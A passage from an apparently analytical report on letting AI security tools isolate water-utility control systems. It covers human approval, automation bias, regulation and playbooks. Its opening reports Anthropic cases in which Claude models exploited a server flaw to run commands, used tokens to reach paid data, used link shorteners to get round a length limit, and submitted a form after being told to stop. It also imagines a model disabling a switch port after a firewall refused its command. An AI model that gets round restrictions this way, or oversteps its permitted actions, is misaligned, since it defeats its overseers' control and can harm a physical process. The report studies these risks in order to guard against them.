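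When a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in the university's server to run commands and finish its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens to reach public data that normally costs money. Several models used link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had set to block unwanted actions.

Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. In response, it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations and fixed training tasks that had rewarded models for working around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in its tests, but we can't tell from this how they would handle a new workaround.

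These cases involved websites, and the models mostly acted to complete their assigned tasks, so the cases don't show that a model would sabotage a plant. Anthropic describes only selected cases, so a utility can't use them to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. An adviser that can only display text couldn't act in this way.

The cases matter more for an adviser that can log in to network equipment. If the firewall rejects a command to block a workstation, a persistent model might disable a switch port instead, and that port might also carry the chlorine PLC's flow signal. Giving the model an account without permission to change the switch would protect the process better than telling it in writing not to touch the switch.

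In another of Anthropic's cases, researchers had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of an online form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. A model connected to a plant could make the same mistake and send a live isolation command because it expected an operator approval step to follow.

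## What surveys and experiments show about the people who approve actions

An approval step protects a plant only if somebody answers the request in time and knows enough to refuse a bad one. Surveys and experiments give a rough idea of how many industrial sites have such people and how well they would judge requests, although most participants in the experiments were students or pilots working on simulators.

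### How industrial sites handle incidents now

*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a survey of 330 professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training company. In the previous year, 22 per cent had a security incident in their OT. They contained 65 per cent of these incidents within 24 hours of detecting them, but only 25 per cent within six hours. Recovery after containment took over a month in 19 per cent of cases. Of all respondents, 57 per cent had a response plan written for OT.

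A day is quick for an office network, but the example hill tank reaches its reserve in 2 hours 20 minutes. The timings come from only about 70 respondents, who were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true figure for containment within a day could be anywhere from 54 to 76 per cent. Water utilities were not among the four largest groups of respondents. Acronis, which sells security software, and two other security companies sponsored the survey, according to Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025) and OPSWAT (2025).

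SANS presented the next edition in November 2026, with 696 respondents. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) reports that 34 per cent had experienced an incident. The rise from the previous edition is too large to be sampling error, but it may reflect a different mix of respondents. Respondents detected 41 per cent of incidents within 24 hours, compared with 49 per cent in 2025. The earlier survey covered so few incidents that this drop could be chance. The 2026 edition also had commercial backing, including from Claroty, the security vendor that produced *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026).

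The answers about manual operation matter more for isolation. Only 15 per cent said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40 per cent didn't know. All the security chiefs in a smaller sample expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over the office network. Someone who approves an isolation on that assumption may be relying on a fallback the operators have never tried.

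Many sites also haven't settled who may give approval. Dean Parsons, who runs exercises at industrial sites, writes for the SANS Institute (2025) that delays often come from uncertainty about who leads containment and who has authority to isolate control systems. This is one consultant's experience, and the sites he lists don't include water utilities.

### How many sites let software act alone

No published survey seems to count the sites that let software block OT traffic without approval. The nearest figures measure different things and come from companies that sell security products.

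Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders in critical infrastructure. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 15 per cent used automation to contain incidents in minutes, up from 10 per cent a year earlier, and that 51 per cent wanted to do so within a year. Some of that automation may act only on office networks. According to Trend's *Honeywell*, 23 per cent of respondents to a Honeywell survey reported autonomous or agentic AI for detecting threats, but AI can detect threats without blocking anything.

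Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) gives a much lower figure, with only 5.0 per cent of respondents having agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, in production for OT security. Just 11.9 per cent had formally mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes. A site without such a map can't easily decide which actions need a person's approval.

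Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) asked directly about authority, but it surveyed general security teams. Respondents' answers varied by job.

| What the AI may do | All respondents | Security chiefs | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone, including some repairs | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Act after a person approves | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| Recommend only | 13% | 5% | 27% |
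| Play no part in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Security chiefs were twice as likely as analysts to say that AI acted alone. This may be because the two groups work for different organisations, but some chiefs may also be wrong about their own settings. People are also unsure what some AI that helps to run plants can do. In a SANS survey on AI threats, 26 per cent of these systems could write data or commands back to the controls, and respondents were unsure whether another 26 per cent could (Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026)).

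### How products set authority

Customers can usually set a tool's authority separately for different equipment. Darktrace's OT product can act alone or wait for confirmation, and customers choose which for each device, type of device or section of the network, according to Cox-Robinson (2024) in *Three Ways AI Secures OT & ICS from Cyber Attacks*. Darktrace's *RESPOND/OT Product Brief* says the product's actions range from cutting connections to isolating devices, directly or through a firewall.

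Microsoft's Defender, which might protect a Windows operator screen, can contain attacks automatically. According to Microsoft's documentation, it can do so without manual approval even when a customer chooses "semi" automation, a setting that is easy to misread as requiring approval for each action. To prevent automatic containment, the customer has to set a group of devices to "no automated response". Customers can also exclude individual users and network addresses.

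Microsoft advises against most exclusions because they weaken the protection. This makes sense for an office, but a water utility has good reason to exclude the screen operators use to adjust chlorine. Microsoft adds that the security team can undo every automatic action, but this restores only the connection, not any water lost in the meantime.

Vendors often describe their products' actions as precise and harmless. Cox-Robinson writes that Darktrace's product stops only anomalous or risky behaviour and lets equipment carry on as normal. Darktrace advertises autonomous controls that isolate risks "without disrupting operations". Neither vendor claim comes with test results from a working plant. There is little independent evidence. In 2021 MITRE tested five vendors' industrial products against a copy of Triton, malware that had attacked a petrochemical plant's safety system, but it assessed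 only whether they detected the attack.

One Darktrace case suggests that an action can be broader than claimed. *How Darktrace Could Have Stopped a Surprise DDoS Incident* (Sosa, 2022) describes an attack on an internet-facing device at a customer that had set the tool to wait for human approval. At 6:36 a.m. the tool proposed blocking all the device's outgoing connections for an hour. Probably nobody was there to approve it. The malware arrived at 6:59, and staff quarantined the device at 8:54, 2 hours 18 minutes after the proposal.

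Sosa presents this as an argument for letting the tool act alone, and it is a good argument for that device. But the one-hour block would have ended at 7:36, well before staff responded, so the tool would have had to renew it. The same block on a PLC could stop the PLC from sending a tank level to the pumps. An hour without that reading may be harmless when the tank is full, but whoever chooses the setting has to know whether it is.

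### Accepting wrong advice

If a tool does require approval, the person may simply give it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine hasn't flagged.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors by having 80 students watch gauges and do other tasks in a simple flight simulation. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right about when a gauge needed attention. The gauges themselves were always accurate.

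When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. A water operator with years of experience would probably do better than a student, but would have less information if the request showed only network alerts.

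A more dependable tool can make its rare failures harder to catch. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 people do three tasks at once while automation handled one of them. Participants detected about 33 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82 per cent when its reliability varied. When people had nothing else to do, they caught nearly all the failures, so workload mattered as well as trust.

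The closest experiment to a treatment plant is *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008). Its 24 participants used an aid that diagnosed faults while supervising a simulated industrial-style process. The researchers recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to check the least. Participants whose training included some wrong diagnoses checked more afterwards.

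This is encouraging for utilities, because they could easily include bad recommendations in a drill. They could also measure whether operators open the tank-level screen before approving an isolation. An approval given without that check adds little, even if the decision turns out to be sound.

### Too many alarms

Security analysts constantly face the base-rate problem. Layman and Roden (2023) tested its effect in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*. Two groups sorted simulated alarms, of which 50 per cent were false for the first group and 86 per cent for the second. The second group's median precision was 47 per cent lower, and its work took 40 per cent longer. The groups didn't differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

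Much of the drop in precision may be arithmetic. If an analyst correctly judges 80 per cent of real alarms and 80 per cent of false ones, precision is 80 per cent when half the alarms are real, but only 39 per cent when 14 per cent are real. The slower work is better evidence that false alarms affect people. But even if approvers stay just as accurate, well over half of the isolations they approve would be needless when only 14 per cent of alarms are real.

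People also tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine in ten of their participants did so. This seems reasonable when half the alarms are true, but at a utility where one alert in a thousand is the start of a real attack, operators who did the same would ignore almost every alert, as Axelsson predicted.

A flood of alarms causes a different problem, because operators have no time to judge any of them. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds. The British safety regulator's investigation criticised the number of alarms and their poor ranking. An isolation can itself set off such a flood, because every device behind the cut link may report a communications fault. An important alarm, such as one for a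 falling chlorine residual, then arrives among dozens of unimportant ones.

### Losing the skill to take over

An operator may have to run the plant by hand after approving an isolation, because the link is gone, or after refusing one, while the intruder is still inside. Skills fade if people don't use them. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without the aid afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the drop.

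Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation partly switched off. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of where they were and what came next. A water operator might similarly remember how to turn a dosing pump's dial but be slow to work out the right setting when the flow changes.

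Kluge and Frank (2014) taught people to start up a simulated wastewater plant and found that a refresher session helped them keep the skill until a later test.

### Whether explanations help

In Darktrace's survey, 74 per cent of the security staff who responded said they were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its output better. Experiments only partly support their confidence in explanations.

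Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering logic questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and people and the AI together did no better with explanations than with a simple confidence score. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 731 people, mostly solving mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations did reduce blind acceptance when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out.

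This difference probably matters for a water plant. "Traffic from workstation 4 is nine times normal" sounds convincing, but an operator at home can't check it. If the explanation is "The contractor's account logged in at 2:10 a.m. and changed the chlorine program," the operator can phone the contractor, which could show that the tool is wrong.

Making people think before they accept an AI's advice may do more to help them reject wrong advice than an explanation would. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people on choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, or wait for its answer. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who received the advice and explanation at once, but they liked these designs less. During an attack, waiting would also delay the response.

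### One operator on call at night

Suppose a small utility has one operator on call, and a request to isolate a controller reaches their phone at 3 a.m. They need 5 minutes to wake and answer, 10 to log in and look at the plant, and 10 to call the contractor whose account triggered the alert. The decision alone takes 25 minutes, which is too long for the example wet well if its pumps have stopped.

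An operator who has just been woken to approve an isolation may also think less clearly. When Wertz and colleagues (2006) woke nine people after a full night's sleep and gave them sums, their scores in the first few minutes were about two-thirds of their later best. If the isolation causes problems, the operator may be unable to reverse it from home, because the remote login may use the link that the tool has cut. Opengear, which sells backup connections for this purpose, surveyed 514 technology and security chiefs. Even in the better-prepared group, 93 per cent were confident that they could isolate compromised systems, but only 15 per cent could reach their equipment securely at once if the main network failed, according to Help Net Security's *Most CIOs and CISOs expect to contain attacks* (2026).

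A second person would help, but few small utilities can pay for one every night. In the 2026 SANS survey, 68 per cent of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay or endanger their response. A third were deploying AI or automation to cover possible staff shortages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). These sites may be buying the tool because they lack the people who would have to supervise it. If an event hit several sites at once, as in July 2026, one operator would also receive many approval requests together.

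Staff often approve after-hours requests by phone or radio because they recognise the caller's voice. An intruder who cloned the operator's voice could therefore approve a damaging isolation or cancel a useful one. Help Net Security reports that one in five respondents to the SANS survey on AI threats had encountered social engineering that used deepfakes.

### When approval becomes a formality

In the earlier base-rate example, the detector produced 1,051 false alerts and caught one attack in two years. If a third of the false alerts come while the operator is asleep, a phone call asking for approval will wake the operator about every other night. An operator who refuses all of these requests without reading them will be right at least 349 times out of 350, while one who approves them all will cut off healthy equipment about 350 times. Either habit lets the operator get more sleep, and the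 utility can still truthfully tell an auditor that a person makes the decision.

Requiring an approval like this can be worse than requiring none. In the earlier case, there is a 20 per cent chance of an attack, and isolating a controller costs $100,000. Isolation prevents $800,000 of harm if done at once and $700,000 after a ten-minute delay. The operator's error rates below are invented.

| Who decides | Average gain |
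|---|---|
| The tool isolates at once | $60,000 |
| An operator approves every request after ten minutes | $40,000 |
| An operator refuses 70 per cent of false alarms and 10 per cent of real ones | $84,000 |

The operator who checks requests adds value despite the delay and the occasional refusal of a correct request, while the one who approves everything adds only delay. If the operator still refuses isolation in the same 10 per cent of real attacks, checking is worthwhile as long as they also refuse it in more than 40 per cent of false alarms.

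That standard isn't hard to meet for someone who knows the plant. The operator may know that a contractor is replacing a radio, that one tower is empty for repainting, or that the tank always runs low on a Monday morning. None of this is in the network traffic. The students who followed wrong advice in the flight simulation could have seen from their gauges that it was wrong, but nothing in their own experience would have made them suspicious.

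The size of this advantage is unknown, because nobody seems to have measured how often water operators would refuse a bad isolation. It also depends on how the tool's question is worded. Even a half-asleep operator can easily say yes to "Approve isolation of PLC 3?" without using any knowledge of the plant. An operator who is asked "Is anyone working on the chlorine controller tonight?" has to supply a fact that the tool doesn't have.

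## What government guidance, standards and law say

Government agencies say utilities should be able to isolate their plants quickly and shouldn't let AI make safety decisions. These two pieces of advice seem to conflict. Both are expert judgement, since the agencies cite no trials in which utilities that followed the advice did better than others.

### AI and safety decisions

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, together with agencies from five other countries, published principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies wrote that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information for operators to act on. Safety here means physical safety, so blocking an office server's traffic is not usually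 a safety decision, but cutting off a chlorine controller can be. It is less clear whether the advice covers anomaly detectors or learned response policies.

The agencies distinguish passive AI, which only recommends, from active AI, which directly influences control. A passive tool's advice can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies urge caution with active tools because a problem can grow before operators notice it, and they advise limiting such control when no person is in the loop. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety limits or readings from a second sensor to determine when a person has to step in.

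The agencies list autonomous defence of office and plant systems among the uses of AI on business networks, so the document does not ban automatic defence. The security vendors Darktrace, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks contributed to it, as did BP and some Australian infrastructure operators.

The agencies advise operators to find out how many false positives to expect and how that compares with the number of real events, but they don't say what ratio would be acceptable. In the earlier example, only about one first alert in a thousand came from a real attack, so this ratio is the figure a utility needs most. A vendor that quotes only a detection rate has left it out.

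Every process that uses AI should also be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies recommend setting performance limits below which the plant stops using the AI, and planning how to bypass or replace it. They also suggest asking vendors whether a product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. If a cloud-based tool isolates a plant by cutting its internet link, the tool loses contact with the plant and can't monitor the tanks or reverse the isolation.

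The agencies say people remain responsible for functional safety whatever tools they use. The principles are voluntary. Their worked example is a system that predicts when a generator needs maintenance, so applying the principles to isolation takes some interpretation.

### Preparing to isolate a plant

The isolation advice came out on 28 July 2026, a day after the Minnesota attacks, though the agencies must have been working on it for longer. It belongs to CI Fortify, a programme to keep critical services running during a crisis. CISA and ASD's ACSC, with international partners, want operators to be able to disconnect vital OT from all other networks and keep supplying customers. The preparation goes roughly as follows:

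1. Identify the vital systems, meaning the smallest set that can deliver the service.
2. Identify critical customers, such as military sites and other lifeline services, and set a target for what they must receive.
3. Group equipment into zones by importance and exposure to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including vendors' remote access, cloud services, radio links and other utilities.
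5. Remove hidden dependencies on other networks, and build the points at which staff can disconnect.
6. Write a plan with a trigger for each stage of isolation.
7. Test the plan regularly and keep a printed copy.

The service target can make manual operation much easier. Suppose the example plant, which normally treats up to 400 m³ an hour, needs only 150 m³ an hour to supply its critical customers. At that constant rate, a dose of 1.5 mg/L takes 225 grams of chlorine an hour, or 1.8 litres of the solution in the earlier example. The operator can set the pump once and check the residual, instead of adjusting the pump whenever demand changes. Other customers would have to use less water or rely on water already in the tanks.

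Hidden dependencies are services on the office network that the plant relies on, often without the operators knowing. The agencies list shared logins, clocks, storage, backups and the servers that translate names into network addresses. If an office server checks the operators' passwords, for example, cutting the office link could lock them out of their screens. Screens that run on shared servers could freeze. Without a common clock, the times in the controllers' logs gradually stop matching, which makes the attack harder to reconstruct.

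The agencies consider physical isolation the most effective kind, but it requires vital systems to have their own switches, routers and computers. They call software controls such as access lists minimally effective and accept them only as a temporary measure. AI tools generally isolate equipment with such controls, by changing a firewall rule or disabling a switch port. An intruder who has taken over the network's management system could reverse the change. The agencies therefore want staff to follow any isolation by checking the routing tables and testing whether traffic can still get through.

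Complete physical isolation may be impossible for a utility with scattered pumping stations. For links that must use a phone company's network, the agencies recommend strong encryption on separate devices, because they consider the encryption built into OT equipment unsuitable. The hill tank could then keep sending its water level to the pumps while the utility cuts its office and internet connections.

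The agencies warn that isolation will force utilities to switch to manual processes and will interrupt communication between systems, and that operators have to plan for this to last. Isolation also makes security updates harder to install, and staff who carry files in on memory sticks may bring in malware. In a crisis, utilities would compete for the same vendors, fuel and chemicals, which is a realistic concern because the July attacks hit dozens of water systems at once.

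Testing one vital system at a time can miss a dependency, so the agencies recommend periodically isolating all of them together. They don't specify how long a test should last. A ten-minute test would probably reveal a login that no longer works, but not a tank that takes two hours to run low.

### The five-stage plan

The guide includes an example plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The right-hand column below applies it to a water utility.

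| Stage | What the company cuts | Likely effect at a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | On-call staff have to drive to the plant |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from the company's own premises | Engineers have to use workstations inside the plant network |
| 3 | All links between OT and other networks | Reports and any services that run on the office side stop |
| 4 | Lower-priority links between OT networks | Some remote sites or neighbouring utilities lose readings |
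| 5 | Every remaining link to the vital systems | The plant runs alone, with more manual work |

Each stage leaves an intruder fewer ways in, but the order can cause trouble at a small utility. If the only operator on duty is at home, stage 1 cuts off that person's view of the plant, so someone should be on the way there before it begins. The agencies want operators to define the triggers in advance and link them to the incident plan, but they offer no sample triggers, so a utility would have to write its own when turning the stages into a playbook.

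The guide does not mention AI. The closest topic it covers is software that configures networks automatically by converting a general instruction into settings on many devices. The agencies warn that an attacker may exploit that conversion step.

### Fitting the two messages together

CI Fortify avoids much of the conflict by having engineers work out the effects of each disconnection before an attack. The person who has to decide during an attack then has less to work out and can act faster.

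Under CI Fortify, a plant mainly disconnects from outside networks and keeps its vital systems working together inside. An AI tool that isolates a single PLC may instead cut it off from the sensors and controllers it needs. A utility therefore can't cite the agencies' support for disconnecting from outside networks as support for isolating a PLC within the plant.

A reasonable reading of the two documents is that AI may report that a trigger has been met, and may cut a connection when engineers have already shown that doing so cannot affect treatment, such as ending a vendor's idle session. When a cut is safe only under certain conditions, such as a full tank, making it is a safety decision that belongs to a person or to a fixed rule that engineers have tested. Neither document contains this division, but it is consistent with both.

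Stage 3 is the hardest to classify because its effects depend on the plant. Cutting the office link delays some reports if the plant has no hidden dependencies, but if operators log in through an office server, it could leave nobody able to correct a chlorine dose. A utility can use the mapping exercise to find out whether an automatic rule that is acceptable elsewhere could be dangerous at its own plant.

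### Automatic blocking in the technical guides

The main technical guides allow automatic blocking but urge caution. NIST's standard reference, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), warns that monitoring tools with automated responses can directly affect the availability of the process. It suggests setting anti-malware software to notify staff instead of quarantining files. It also notes that shutting down and restarting equipment may not be feasible when a tool finds an anomaly.

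In one accident they list, a security patch and the accompanying reboot stopped a large engineering oven at NASA from running properly, and a fire destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

Other parts of the guide favour quick action. Stouffer and colleagues suggest that unstaffed sites may need a way to be shut down or disconnected remotely until someone arrives. They also say that software-defined networking can isolate a device quickly, though CI Fortify warns that an attacker may exploit this kind of software. For federal systems where a failure would do moderate or severe harm, the recommended controls include automated incident handling. NIST uses this term for software that supports the response team, for instance by collecting evidence, so the control doesn't require automated isolation.

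The guide's third revision, published in 2023, predates most of the AI tools now on sale. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (January 2026) proposed adding or expanding advice on AI, machine learning and anomaly detection in a fourth revision. The third revision remains current until NIST publishes a final replacement.

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with four other US government bodies, gives more specific advice on containment. Zero trust means assuming that an intruder may already be inside and continually checking users and devices, rather than trusting them because of where they connect. The guide advises carefully limiting what is blocked, because blocking can interfere with operators' work or compromise a safety-critical process. It also recommends that plans define when and where to disconnect systems and name the people authorised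 in advance to do so.

CISA and its partners say, for example, that if an intruder compromises a safety network, which carries signals for the systems that are meant to prevent accidents, stopping operations can limit the harm to financial losses. In their other example, the compromised machine is an engineering workstation that is already disconnected, and the owner may choose to keep running. The first example is harder to apply at a water plant, where stopping can endanger health by lowering the pressure in the pipes.

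The same guide suggests "soft segmentation" as a possible first step before full isolation, describing it only as a carefully defined dividing point within the network. At a water utility, that might mean a firewall that blocks new connections into the dosing zone but lets the existing flow readings through.

IEC 62443 is an international series of security standards for industrial control systems, and buyers often write it into contracts. Part 3-3, which covers whole systems, lists support for essential functions as a general constraint (IEC (2013)). These functions include the control loop itself and operators' ability to view and command equipment. Security measures must not harm them unless a risk assessment justifies it. For example, the system must not lock an account that operators need for an essential function, even briefly. An AI tool that revoked a shift's shared login could break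 this rule even if it left every PLC alone.

The standard also describes an island mode, in which a system blocks all communication across its boundary. It requires essential functions to continue in this mode, which is close to the last stage of the CI Fortify plan. Part 3-3 requires island mode only at the two highest of its four security levels, and doesn't specify whether a person or software should switch it on.

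A purchaser shouldn't assume that a device has island mode. The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source project that provides base software for industrial products, lists it among the requirements for network devices in Part 4-2. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-5* marks it as something the project's own software doesn't provide, so the application has to add it. A contract should also state which edition of the standard applies, because the text of Part 3-3 described here dates from 2013 and IEC (2025) noted that its committee was revising parts of the series.

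### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property.

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, narrows this. Components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components, whereas a system that monitors water pressure may count. Recitals guide courts but don't have the force of the articles themselves. Applied to tools like those in earlier sections, the distinction would probably work like this:

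| Tool | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Blocks suspicious traffic and is sold only for cybersecurity | Not high-risk |
| Monitors water pressure and closes valves to protect the supply | High-risk |
| Detects intrusions and stops chemical pumps | Unclear, because it has two purposes |

Because the exemption depends on a tool's purpose and not on the equipment it can affect, a product sold only for cybersecurity could cut off a chlorine controller and still fall outside the high-risk rules. A utility could also bring a tool under those rules by accident. If it connects a cybersecurity product to the valves and uses it to protect the supply, it may have changed the product's intended purpose. It would then take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops or markets a system.

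Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The people who oversee a system must be able to override it and stop it safely, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Utilities that use such a system must assign trained people to oversee it and must keep its logs for at least six months.

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. Under the Act as originally passed, the duties for high-risk systems in water supply were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A utility would need to check the current official text before relying on either date.

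The NIS2 Directive, a separate EU cybersecurity law, covers drinking water and wastewater, mainly at medium-sized and large organisations. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Under NIS2, an incident is any event that compromises a service or its data, even if no attacker was involved. A utility would therefore probably have to report a serious outage that its own security tool caused by mistake.

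### What US water utilities must do

American law requires water utilities to plan for cyberattacks but largely lets them choose their defences. Under the America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, a community drinking water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks, including those to its automated systems, and prepare an emergency response plan. It must review both every five years and certify to the EPA that it has done so. The smallest systems covered have until the end of December 2026 to complete the current round of response plans.

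The plan has to include ways to lessen the impact of a malicious act, but the law doesn't mention AI or require a utility to be able to isolate its OT. Braham, with about 1,700 people, is too small to be covered. The requirement also doesn't apply to wastewater systems, including sewage lift stations like the 14 that Plymouth lost contact with.

In March 2023, the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and water associations challenged this in court, and the EPA withdrew it that October. A 2022 law requires covered organizations to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the requirement takes effect only through a final rule from CISA. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for that rule, so utilities may need to check whether it now applies to them. States can also set their own requirements.

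Ordinary drinking water rules restrict isolation more tightly than any of these. A plant that treats surface water must not let the disinfectant residual in the water entering the pipes stay below 0.2 mg/L for more than four hours. If the residual falls below that level even briefly, the utility must tell the state by the end of the next business day. In the earlier example, a frozen flow reading cut the morning dose to under 0.4 mg/L, and the water might have used up all of it. If the dose dropped at 6 a.m. and nobody corrected it, the utility could be in violation soon after 10 a.m.

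Larger surface-water plants must also monitor the disinfectant residual continuously. If the monitoring equipment fails, staff may take samples by hand every four hours instead, but for no more than five working days. A long isolation that stopped the analyser from recording could exceed that limit. A utility that plans to isolate its plant for weeks should keep the recorder on the plant's side of the isolation point, or agree on an alternative with the state beforehand.

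### Who answers for a wrong isolation

The utility is responsible first, because drinking water rules apply to the water system and make no general exception for software mistakes. If an AI tool isolates the chlorine controller and the chlorine residual stays too low, the state or the EPA can take action against the utility as if an employee had isolated it.

The plant operator may also be held accountable. Surface-water plants must have qualified operators who meet state requirements, and a licensing authority could ask why an operator approved an unsafe isolation or left the plant without adequate supervision. In the EU, NIS2 requires an organisation's management to approve its cybersecurity measures, and management can be held liable for breaches of that duty.

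Customers who fall ill could sue, but in the United States they would usually have to show negligence. Many water utilities also belong to cities, which state laws protect from some claims. The joint AI principles are voluntary, but a court could still treat them as evidence of what a careful utility would do. Letting a language model make a safety decision would be hard to defend because the agencies advised against it. Failing to isolate during a real attack could also lead to a negligence claim.

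Recovering money from the vendor may be difficult because software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, and American courts haven't settled how far product liability law covers software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a person injured by a defective tool won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive covers harm to individuals, so a utility would still have to rely on its contract to recover the cost of lost production or overtime.

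The contract should therefore specify who pays for a false alarm. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend requiring vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They also want the operator to control when AI features are on. A utility could also require the vendor to pay for the consequences of an isolation outside the agreed limits, though a small utility may have little bargaining power.

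The outcome of any dispute would depend on who or what gave the command. The agencies recommend logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If the tool uses an engineer's login, investigators may not be able to tell whether the engineer or the software disabled a switch port. The log should also record when each approval was requested and given, because an approval given four seconds after the request would be good evidence that nobody had checked the tanks.

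## Staged recommendations, pre-approved playbooks and rollback

To prevent a bad isolation, a utility has to decide in advance what its AI tool may do on given evidence, who takes over from it, and how staff undo an isolation. Nobody seems to have published a trial of these safeguards at a working water utility. The evidence comes from simulations, a factory demonstration and tests on office networks, so much of the case for the safeguards is engineering argument.

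### Matching the action to the evidence

In a staged response, the tool first recommends steps that don't affect the process, and recommends stronger ones only as evidence of an attack grows. The right step depends on how likely an attack is, how easily staff can undo the step and its effects, and the state of the plant.

Ghanem's learned policy follows this pattern. It begins with identity checks and recording, then checks that backups and recovery routes work before any strong containment. If the suspicious work turns out to be genuine, the policy relaxes the extra checks.

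Staging can fail in several ways. An intruder may move so fast that the first visible sign is a changed chlorine target. The tool should then skip to the step that fits the damage. An intruder who learns the threshold that triggers a step can stay just below it. A step that sounds mild can also do harm. For example, if the tool ends a remote session while a vendor is halfway through loading a new program, the PLC may stop with an incomplete one.

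Waiting too long also does harm. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a draft NIST guide by Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026), describes a staged attack on a small laboratory production line with a conveyor and a robot. In the scenario, someone with a stolen password kept changing which product the line made while the factory was unstaffed. Managers blamed an operator, and four shifts went wrong before an engineer set an alarm for any connection to the conveyor's PLC.

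When the alarm sounded the next day, the operator pressed a button that isolated the line from the rest of the network. Production continued from the local screens. The response plan also authorised the operator to shut the unit down, but the team decided this wasn't necessary. The researchers wrote the script themselves, so the demonstration shows that commercial equipment can carry out these steps, but not whether staff would choose them in a real attack.

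### What a playbook entry has to fix

A pre-approved playbook is a written response plan. Operators and engineers agree on its triggers, steps and limits before any incident. Ghanem calls for a catalogue that defines every action the tool may take. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough to use, but "Block suspicious traffic" would still need someone to specify the protocol, the two ends of the connection, the duration and the approver.

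Ghanem's entries cover the assets, the security benefit, the side effects, the approval, the maximum duration, the rollback and the record to keep. A water utility should add a trigger and the plant conditions under which the action is safe. An entry might look like this:

| Field | Suspend the chlorine vendor's remote access |
|---|---|
| Assets | One account at the remote-access gateway |
| Trigger | A login with no booked job, then a connection to the dosing PLC |
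| Plant conditions | No program transfer under way |
| Approver | None, but the tool phones the on-call operator at once |
| Time limit | A supervisor reviews it by 8 a.m.; it doesn't lapse by itself |
| Side effects | This vendor can't help remotely; other vendors still can |
| Rollback | The supervisor restores the account after phoning the vendor |
| Record | Evidence, time, action and result |

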